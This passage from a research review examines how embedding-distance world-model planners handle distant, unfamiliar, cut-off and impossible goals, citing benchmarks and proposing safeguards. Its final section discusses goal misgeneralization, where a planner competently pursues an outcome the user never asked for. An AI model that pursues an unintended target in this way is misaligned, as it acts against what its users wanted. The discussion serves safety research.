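| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% | 27% |
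| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% | 24% |
| Contrastive RL | 89.3% | 14.7% | 16% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% | 43% |

With complete recordings, the planner did worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it can't fully benefit from good trajectories because it learns only what actions do, while the other methods also learn which actions to take.

Without crossings, the planner did better than the goal-conditioned methods, but its lead over HIQL could be due to chance. Across three training runs, the standard deviation was 5.9 points for the planner and 13.8 for HIQL. The planner's lead over GCBC is much clearer.

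The agent has seen both rooms in this test, so the goals are familiar, but the pairing of start and goal is new. The data also contains no crossings between the rooms, so the agent can't join recordings as it could in the plus-sign example, and the predictor has to extrapolate to steps through the doorway. Sobal and colleagues credit the planner's remaining success to its learned dynamics. They didn't test whether the failures came from the predictor or from the embedding distance.

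HILP's perfect score shows that moving toward a goal's embedding can work across a gap in the data if the embedding has the right shape. But no recorded agent went through the doorway, so, as in the earlier corridor example, success depended on a correct guess.

#### Short or aimless recordings

The planner also did better than the goal-conditioned methods when the recorded trajectories were short. The longest trip between the rooms takes around 90 steps, and Sobal and colleagues cut the trajectories to as few as 16. The goal-conditioned methods failed, probably because they never trained on distant goals. Drawing some training goals from other trajectories didn't help. The planner and HILP also did better when the recorded agent moved at random. Such trajectories seldom go far, but the predictor can still learn from each step what an action does.

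With only a few thousand recorded steps, the planner succeeded almost half the time, more than any other method. HILP needed far more data.

When the data are good and the goals are familiar, a goal-conditioned policy seems to be the better choice. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on LeWM's embeddings to output the next action from the current embedding, the goal embedding and the number of steps left. It learned from hindsight-relabeled recordings. In 200 trials per task, it compared with LeWM's own CEM planner as follows:

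| Task | Goal-conditioned network | CEM planner |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (a dot crosses between two rooms) | 100% | 84% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 99.7% | 70.3% |
| Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 84.2% | 82.5% |

Each decision also took less than a hundredth of the time. Part of the gap on Reacher may come from the scoring rules. LeWM's original test counts a shoulder joint that has turned a full extra circle as a failure, even though the arm is in the right position. When You and colleagues changed this and other rules, the success rate of LeWM's planner on Reacher rose from 86% to 99.6%.

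### New maze layouts

In Sobal and colleagues' study, the planner had its clearest advantage when they tested agents in mazes with new wall layouts. For training, they recorded random movement in 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes, with a million steps in total each time. The agents saw each maze from above, so the goal images, unlike those in the two-room task, showed walls in places the networks had never seen.

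The planner did best, and it was the only method that succeeded reliably after training on just five mazes. The others got worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes. All six methods had success rates of 97% to 100% when they were trained and tested in one fixed maze, so the change of layout caused the failures.

Moving a wall can change the best action far from the wall, because the whole route changes. A policy has to map the picture to the new best action, whereas a predictor only has to model a dot stopping when it hits a wall. However, the planner's predictor in this test was a small convolutional network, which applies the same local rule everywhere in the picture, so some of the planner's advantage may come from this network design and not from planning.

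The mazes were also small, with 16 cells, and Sobal and colleagues generated them so that all open cells were connected. Every goal was therefore reachable, so the test didn't measure what the planner does with unreachable goals.

### Distant goals and false low points

The 2026 studies of LeWM mostly use familiar goals and vary their distance. You et al. started with TwoRoom, which looks like the easiest of LeWM's four benchmark tasks. The planner succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 recorded steps away, but only 27% at 75 steps.

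To find out why, they mapped the squared distance to the goal embedding, much like the value maps in an earlier section, by placing the dot at 1,882 positions and encoding each image. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the distance put positions in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true path length). Over the whole map, the correlation was −0.17, so the distance was useless as a guide from far away.

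The map had a low point at the goal but also false low points elsewhere. In every failed attempt, the agent got trapped in one region and stayed there until the end. In one case, it ended at a position with a lower score than 97% of the map, though still 83 pixels from the goal by the shortest route.

The embeddings still contained the dot's position, and methods that use only each embedding's nearest neighbors could rebuild the floor plan from them. You et al. conclude that the embeddings lie on a curved surface, or manifold. The planner measures the straight-line distance between embeddings, which can be much shorter than the distance along the surface, just as two cars on neighboring hairpin bends of a mountain road can be 20 meters apart through the air and a kilometer apart by road.

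Their remedy is to encode 5,000 recorded images, link pairs that are among each other's 15 nearest neighbors, and score a predicted outcome by the length of the shortest path through the links to the goal. The encoder and predictor stay the same. Each figure in the next table comes from 300 start-goal pairs. The farthest goals are 75 steps away in TwoRoom and 100 in the other tasks.

| Task | Squared distance, 25 steps | Graph distance, 25 steps | Squared distance, farthest | Graph distance, farthest |
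|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91% | 99.8% | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher | 99.6% | 99.4% | 81% | 100% |
| Cube | 48% | 58% | 35% | 51% |
| PushT | 91% | 91% | 13% | 28% |

Prediction errors did not cause the failures in TwoRoom. When You and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, which makes no errors, success at 75 steps on a subset of 100 pairs fell from 24% to 19% with squared distance and rose from 94% to 100% with graph distance. Searching four times as many candidates raised success with squared distance by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

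Even with the simulator, graph distance reached only 74% on Cube and 36% on PushT at the farthest goals. You et al. suspect that contact is the difficulty. A gripper a few millimeters from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but it can't lift the cube.

The graph also can't represent a one-way door, because its links work in both directions. If the links leave the graph in separate pieces, the method joins the pieces, so every goal gets a finite distance, even if it is unreachable.

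#### Look-alike images across a wall

LeWM trains its encoder on recordings of the task, but other planners use encoders trained on large image collections. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found the same problem with two such encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2. In their two-room task, a ball just across the wall from the goal looks almost like a ball at the goal, so the two embeddings are close.

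With I-JEPA, the planner reached 21 of 25 goals in the ball's own room but only 6 of 25 in the other room. A small network called an adapter was then trained to reshape the embeddings before the planner compares them. It learned mainly from successful trips, which started near a goal at first and farther away later in training, on the assumption that later images in a trip are closer to the goal than earlier ones. With the adapter, the planner reached 24 of 25 goals in the other room, and its overall success rose from 54% to 98%. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%.

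#### Why the distance levels off

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, give a statistical reason for the weak signal far from the goal. Take two embeddings from one trajectory, k steps apart. Their average squared distance is

D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k)

where B(k) depends on the average and spread of each embedding on its own, and q(k) measures how much the two vary together. Neighboring images have much in common, so q is large and the distance is small. As k grows, q can shrink toward a floor, and the distance then levels off.

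For example, suppose B is always 2 and q is 0.8^k. The distance rises from 0.40 at one step to 0.72 at two steps, but by only 0.005 between 20 and 21 steps, a difference that a small prediction error would hide. Values for distant goals similarly bunch together near zero. When Yu and Ye measured the two terms in recordings from two navigation tasks, B changed little and the changes in q became smaller with distance.

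To fix this, they trained a small network on sets of three images, each set from one trajectory. The network learns a distance that is shorter from the earliest image to the middle one than from the earliest to the last. Replacing the squared distance with this learned distance raised LeWM's average success rate over four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%.

This remedy puts a network trained on goals back into the planner. As with hindsight relabeling, that network's training data contains no unreachable goals.

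### Planning fails even with perfect predictions

A planner can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove this with a simple construction. An agent moves along the curve (s, s²) toward the goal at s = 2, which is the point (2, 4). Each action raises s by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead, so it can see at most 0.625 further along. Its predictions are exact, and its search always finds the best option. The squared distance to the goal is (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²:

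| Position s | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the goal | 15.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0 |

From s = −1, every position within the planning horizon is farther from the goal than the start, so the best-scoring plan is to do nothing and the agent never moves. With a horizon of 11 actions, the planner would find a position with a lower score (17.5 at s = 0.375), and the agent would move. The agent would also move if the planner scored plans by the distance left along the curve, because that distance falls with every step.

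Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far ahead a goal can be before a planner stops reliably ranking an expert's actions above random ones. They used a simulated robot arm and world models built on five pretrained encoders. At a point in an expert's demonstration, the model scored the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives by how close each came to an image from later in the demonstration. They define the plannable range as the distance to the farthest target for which, on average, no more than 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert's steps.

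With five predicted steps, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. Predicting all the way to the target extended the range to at least 20 steps, but using a predictor 81 times larger didn't extend it.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the real simulator and scored outcomes by the true distances of the hand and the objects from their target positions. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps. The predictor and the embedding can't explain the drop in the simulator test, because that test didn't use them.

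The spurious low points in TwoRoom are a different fault, because there the embedding distance did not correctly reflect which positions were close. A score that measures the remaining route would fix both faults, as would a target close enough for the planner to reach within its look-ahead.

### Nearer targets

Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether nearer targets help a planner that looks five steps ahead and replans after every step. Across 16 tasks, the planner succeeded in 30% of episodes when its target was an image of the finished task. Looking 30 steps ahead with the same amount of computation raised the success rate to 47%. Keeping the five-step look-ahead but giving the planner a new subgoal five steps ahead each time it replanned raised the rate to 76%. The subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, so a robot without an expert would need another source.

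Liu and colleagues take the nearer targets from recordings. Their method looks for a recorded segment that begins like the current image and ends like the goal image, then aims the planner at the image five actions into that segment. They tested it on LeWM's four tasks with goals 100 to 150 actions away. A CEM planner that plans five actions ahead succeeded 9.2% of the time when aimed at the final goal and 59.8% with the nearer targets. LeWM's own planner, which plans 25 actions ahead, reached 26.6%. Two rounds of search toward a nearer target beat 30 rounds toward the final goal on every task.

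The method uses information that a user couldn't provide, the number of actions between the start and the goal in the recording, and it searches for shorter segments as the agent proceeds. In a variant that ranks recorded actions instead of sampling new ones, success fell from 83.8% to 9.6% when the segment length stayed fixed.

Liu and colleagues also recorded how the planner failed, which few studies do. When the planner aimed for the final goal on PushT, 100 of its 125 failures were stalls, in which almost nothing relevant to the task moved near the end. When it aimed for nearer targets, all 89 successes included a detour that temporarily took the agent or the block farther from the goal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos show a similar failure, in which the ball stays in its starting room until time runs out. By the standard of the first section, an agent that stops at a local minimum of the distance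 to the goal fails in an orderly way.

### How unfamiliar the goals were

Most of these studies test distant goals, not unfamiliar ones. The next table shows where the goal images came from.

| Study | Source of the goal images | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues, two rooms | Random positions in the other room | The pairing of start and goal, in the data without crossings |
| Sobal and colleagues, mazes | Random positions in new mazes | The layout of the walls |
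| You and colleagues | Later images from episodes used in training | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Later images from recorded episodes, from the validation set on three of four tasks | The exact images, on those three tasks |
| Yu and Ye | Mostly expert recordings kept out of training | The exact images |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | Ten positions per task that the adapter had not trained on | The positions, for the adapter only |
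| Alrasheed and colleagues | Expert runs of the same episode, or an image from another episode | Three of the 16 tasks |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, a controller that found the closest recorded segment and replayed its actions, without predicting anything, succeeded 83% of the time. This shows how similar such goals are to the recorded data.

None of these experiments deliberately gives a planner an impossible goal image, and You and colleagues say they did not test goals outside their graph's coverage. Sobal and colleagues' experiments in new mazes are the most direct test of planning with unfamiliar goal images, and every goal in them was reachable.

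Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and the doorway and checked whether the embedding distance still put positions in the right order. For positions across the wall from the goal, the unadapted distance ordered 48.5% of pairs correctly, which is about chance. An adapter trained on a single layout raised this to 77.1%. They didn't run the planner in the new layouts.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on real-robot recordings that differed from its training data. The model ranked the recorded actions above the alternatives for targets one step ahead, but it was close to chance at ten steps. The unfamiliar data may not explain the drop, because none of the researchers' other models worked beyond five steps on the same recordings either. The model never controlled the robot in this test.

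In another of their experiments, the goal image came from a different episode of the same task. If that image shows a fixed object in another place, no action can reproduce it, so it would be a cut-off goal. With all three encoders, the planner succeeded less often with these images than with subgoals 20 or 5 steps ahead. But the images were also farther away than the subgoals, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the mismatch.

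## What the findings predict for embedding-distance planners

Researchers have rarely tested embedding-distance planners on goals outside their training data. The predictions below are therefore inferences from experiments on policies and value functions, adjusted for how planners differ from both.

### How a planner differs from a policy

A goal-conditioned policy can fail on an unfamiliar goal because its network was never trained to choose an action for that input. A planner has no policy network and searches for actions the same way for every goal. Its predictor doesn't take the goal as input, so an unfamiliar goal doesn't make the predictions from a familiar state any worse.

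Sobal and colleagues gave their planner a task that the goal-conditioned policies they tested could not attempt. An agent had to stay out of reach for 100 steps while a second agent chased it along the shortest path. Without retraining, they reversed the sign of the planner's score so that it looked for outcomes far from the chaser's position. The planner escaped more efficiently than HILP, which they adapted by reversing its direction of movement.

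However, a planner's search can also leave the training data. The planner keeps the action sequences with the best predicted outcomes, which favors sequences whose prediction errors happen to place the outcome near the goal. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this risk for planners built on LeWM. The same selection effect misled the corridor agent.

The effect seems small on familiar goals. You et al. tested a score that combined straight-line distance with a penalty for predicted embeddings far from the recorded ones. Compared with the ordinary score, it raised success by 1 to 14 points in 4 of 12 settings and lowered it slightly in the other 8. The effect could be larger on unfamiliar goals, because the lowest scores may then go to outcomes that the predictor had little training data on.

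Many planners also replan after every step or block of actions, which corrects prediction errors as new images arrive but doesn't correct errors in the score. The trapped agents in TwoRoom replanned repeatedly and stayed where they were.

A pretrained encoder may cover far more than the robot's own recordings, so it can give a sensible embedding to an object the robot has never handled. But the predictor still has to learn from those recordings what the robot's actions do to that object. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that recognizing a situation and predicting how actions change it are separate abilities, even on familiar behavior. A simple readout could recover the speed of a simulated running robot from the embeddings of three LeWM models. But when the models predicted how different motor commands would change that speed over five steps, their predictions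 were less accurate than assuming no effect.

The predicted change in the whole embedding pointed in broadly the right direction. The part that encodes speed pointed almost at a right angle to the real change and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A score that compares whole embeddings could easily miss this error. Five models of another design, PreJEPA, did not show this severe distortion. Vakalis does not claim that the distortion makes planners fail.

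Some planners replace plain distance with a learned cost, or add a learned value to it. TD-MPC, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe it, combines a short search with a value estimate for what lies beyond the search horizon. Learned costs can help a great deal on reachable goals. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three objectives, which had planning success rates of 26%, 88% and 98%. The objective that best predicted spatial distance was not the most successful, because planning requires an estimate of how many steps remain.

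Embedding-distance planners should make the same errors as value functions. For example, a planner with perfect predictions and a short horizon would get stuck above the wall in the three-row maze if it scored outcomes with the network whose values ignored the wall. The agent that followed those values got stuck there too.

### One impossible goal and three outcomes

Suppose a robot arm can put its only cube in a cupboard, put it on a shelf, or leave it on the table. The user supplies an edited goal picture that shows the cube both in the cupboard and on the shelf. The encoder outputs two numbers. The first is 3 when a cube is in the cupboard, the second is 4 when a cube is on the shelf, and each is otherwise 0, so the goal embedding is (3, 4).

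| Outcome | Embedding | Distance to the goal | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in the cupboard | (3, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Cube on the shelf | (0, 4) | 3 | 0 |
| Cube on the table | (0, 0) | 5 | 0 |

The planner puts the cube on the shelf, which matches one feature of the goal and misses the other. It receives no sign that the goal is impossible, because some candidate always has the lowest score. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) labels each planner failure as a search error or a scoring error, but this failure fits neither, because the search found the best-scoring outcome and the score correctly measured which outcome looks most like the picture.

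The encoder's scale determines which half of the goal the robot achieves. If the first number were 5 for a cube in the cupboard, the goal would be (5, 4). The cupboard outcome would then be 4 from the goal and the shelf outcome 5 from it, so the robot would choose the cupboard. The calculation doesn't include the user's preference between the two.

An exact value function gives 0 for all three outcomes, which indicates that the robot should not try, but a learned one may not. The network in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* computes a value as minus the distance between two encodings. If its encoders produced the embeddings in the table, it would output −4, −3 and −5 and rank the outcomes as the planner does. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, the correct value is −10 for each. The network could represent this by placing the goal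 10 units from all three outcomes, but training gives it no signal to do so unless the data includes failures to reach such goals.

### Predictions for the five kinds of goal

For each kind of unfamiliar goal, the table gives the predicted behavior of a planner that minimizes plain embedding distance and the result that would contradict that prediction.

| Kind of goal | Predicted behavior | Observation that would refute it |
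|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | The agent heads for the goal, and most failures begin where the recordings end | Failures begin well inside the recorded area, or a perfect predictor doesn't reduce them |
| New pairing | If the recordings cover every step of the route, success matches that on familiar pairs at the same distance | Success is clearly lower on the new pairs |
| Distant | The agent stops at a false low point and stays there | Most failed agents wander, or a larger search alone fixes the failures |
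| Cut-off | The agent moves as if the way were open until something stops it | The agent's route changes before it reaches the obstacle |
| Impossible | The agent settles on a partial match, and on much the same one each time | Its final states are as scattered as those of random actions |

#### Uncovered goals

On the robot benchmark, the best weighted imitation methods kept most of their success on held-out goals, where the same skill worked. A value function has to predict whether an unseen corridor is open. A planner predicts what each action does, which should often be easier than predicting which action is best. Sobal and colleagues' results in new mazes are consistent with this.

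The advantage disappears if actions have different effects in the unseen region, such as on a patch of ice. It also disappears if the encoder was trained only on the recordings and gives the new region nearly the same embeddings as an old one. The graph distance from You and colleagues would probably do worse here than plain distance. It connects the goal to its four nearest recorded images, so the agent will probably head for the recorded place that looks most like the goal and may stop there.

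The test is to remove every recording that enters one room, retrain, and set goals a few steps inside that room. Keeping the trips short limits the influence of false low points. If the planner fails, replacing the predictor with the simulator, as You and colleagues did for familiar goals, would show whether the predictor caused the failures.

#### New pairings

Imitation learners struggle with new start-goal pairings because no training example joins the start to the goal. This explanation doesn't apply to embedding-distance planners, whose predictors learn from individual moves rather than start-goal pairs. Sobal and colleagues' planner did much worse when its training data had no door crossings, but that data also lacked the individual steps through the doorway. A fair test would keep examples of every step and remove only the trajectories that contain both the start and the goal.

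The prediction doesn't apply to planners that learn their distance function from images in the same trajectory, such as Yu and Ye's. The distance network is itself trained on particular start-goal pairs, so the gap between familiar and new pairings could return.

#### Distant goals

This prediction is the safest because the failure has already appeared with familiar goals. When Liu and colleagues gave a planner distant goals on PushT, most of its failures were stalls. In tests by You and colleagues, a larger search barely helped. The only inference is that the same failure will occur with other encoders and with goals that are both distant and unfamiliar.

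#### Cut-off goals

A value function can in principle learn that a door opens only one way, though hindsight relabeling gives it few examples of failure. Straight-line distance between embeddings cannot represent this because it is the same in both directions, so the planner can account for the one-way door only through its predictor.

If the recordings include attempts to push the locked door, the predictor should show the agent stopping there, and the planner will choose the state on the agent's side of the door that looks most like the goal. If they don't, the predictor may show the agent passing through, and the agent will keep pushing. The agent can also lock itself out, because it will step through a door if the far side looks closer to the goal, even when the only route to the goal starts in the hall.

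An experimenter could run the planner with the same start and goal, with the door locked and unlocked. The two routes should be the same up to the door, apart from randomness in the search.

#### Impossible goals

In the sword game, the distance estimator placed impossible targets close to every other state. Embedding distance can mislead the agent even without that error, because even if an impossible target image lies far from every real state, one of those states is still the nearest to it.

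The predictions are least certain when the goal picture is unlike anything in the encoder's training data. Its embedding may have little to do with the scene, so the outcome with the nearest embedding might not look like even a partial match. The agent should still end up in much the same place on each attempt, since it minimizes the same score every time. An experimenter could check this by giving the planner one impossible picture 50 times from the same start and comparing the spread of final states with the spread after random actions.

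### Three safeguards

#### A limit on the remaining distance

The simplest safeguard is to reject a goal if the agent stops making progress while the distance is still above some limit. In the cube example, a limit of 2 would reject the goal, because the best outcome is 3 away. The check has to wait until progress stops because a planner with a short look-ahead also starts far from reachable goals.

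Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit from past cases, could set the distance above which a planner rejects a goal. If a robot has completed 99 runs to reachable goals and its owner accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting another such goal, the limit is the 95th smallest of the 99 final distances. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the method to decide when a predicted transition counts as out of distribution. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a spill is likely enough that a robot handling a bottle should switch to a fallback controller. Neither paper sets a limit on the distance to a goal.

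The guarantee holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning roughly that it could have been one of them. An unfamiliar goal usually fails this condition. A limit based on successful runs also controls only how often the robot rejects reachable goals, not how many impossible goals it accepts.

Embedding-distance planners can also miss small differences. If the goal image differs from a reachable scene only by a sword in the agent's hand, the remaining distance may be so small that the agent reports success. A large remaining distance doesn't show whether the goal is impossible or the planner got stuck in a local minimum on the way to a reachable goal.

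#### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a single network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, whereas disagreement among several networks shows that they are extrapolating. MOPO, one of the methods it covers, subtracts a penalty proportional to the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward for each imagined step.

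*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal in four simulated control tasks, using the type of world model found in the Dreamer agents. Disagreement among five networks reliably indicated error in a single predicted step. Over longer predictions, the model tended to drift toward familiar situations, where the networks agreed again even though the prediction no longer matched reality. A planner could then treat a plan as reliable because its predicted ending looks familiar. The maps that show this drift are qualitative, and the drift may not occur in LeWM, which has a different design. Vakalis also found, in a model from the Dreamer family, that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but less well farther away.

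Even a perfect disagreement signal can fail to detect an impossible goal. The robot in the cube example may have learned exactly how to put a cube on a shelf. All the networks would then agree on all three outcomes, because their predictions would be accurate even though the goal is impossible. Disagreement is more useful for goals the training data doesn't cover, but penalizing it would discourage the agent from using an open corridor, as pessimistic value learning does.

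#### A learned feasibility check

Of the three safeguards, a feasibility check addresses the problem most directly. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator helped in the sword game, but it learned to reject generated targets, and a user's edited photograph may look nothing like them.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) adds a similar check to a planner that compares embeddings. A network learns to score whether one embedding can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Its negative examples include pairs from the recorded trajectories and from the same training batch, and it also trains on the model's own predicted outcomes. During planning, the score adjusts the goal distance so the search favors outcomes that are close to the goal and reachable.

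This should help with false low points, and with one-way doors if the recordings contain them. But a method that relies on recorded images for its negatives has no examples of impossible goals. The check also changes only which candidate the planner picks. If every candidate gets a low reachability score, the planner still picks one, so the robot needs a separate rule for refusing.

Refusal is also a problem for a planner whose goal comes from a user. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent whose target fails the check can generate another one or explore at random. The planner can't replace the user's goal, and random movement is a poor response on a real robot, so it would have to stop and ask. The evaluator's tendency to reject reachable goals that no recording comes near matters more when each rejection stops the robot.

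### Harmless incompetence or competent pursuit

People who disagree about how much trouble unfamiliar goals cause may have different failures in mind. Zhao's thesis discusses a distinction that Langosco and colleagues drew in 2022 between capability misgeneralization, in which the agent loses its skill in the new situation, and goal misgeneralization, in which it keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong target.

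There is a strong case that today's planners fail harmlessly. The models that Alrasheed and colleagues tested could guide a robot arm only toward nearby targets. Planners that aim at distant goals mostly stall, and an agent that stands still usually does little damage. If an unfamiliar goal also degrades the predictions, the agent should become worse at reaching any outcome, including a bad one. But a stalled arm can still press against a door, and a robot that dithers can drop what it holds, as the one with the pepper did.

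A planner might competently pursue a goal the user didn't intend, because little of its skill depends on the goal. Sobal and colleagues' planner fled from a chaser although nobody had trained it to flee. In the cube example, the robot would smoothly and deliberately make a placement that the user never asked for. The robots that repeated a trained task instead of following a new instruction behaved similarly, and an observer who did not know the instruction would have thought they succeeded. Those robots ran imitation policies, though, so their behavior illustrates competent failure but doesn't show that planners will fail this way.

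The incompetence may also be temporary. Planners have succeeded more often when given nearer subgoals or when measuring distance along a graph. These changes help a planner reach whichever target scores best, but they don't check whether the goal makes sense, so they should turn some stalls into competent pursuit of a partial match. Zhao argues that a feasibility check reduces both kinds of failure, because judging a target requires knowing what the agent can do, and an agent that judges well is less likely to favor a bad target.

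Current planners will most likely reach a partial match competently when it lies within the look-ahead, and stall when every match is far away. An experiment could test this by giving one planner a set of impossible pictures whose closest real matches are 5 to 50 steps away, then repeating the trials with nearer subgoals. If the agent stalls just as often when the match is close, the incompetence reading is right even at short range. If better planning doesn't change the number of wrong outcomes the agent completes, there is much less reason to worry that competence will turn stalls into wrong outcomes.
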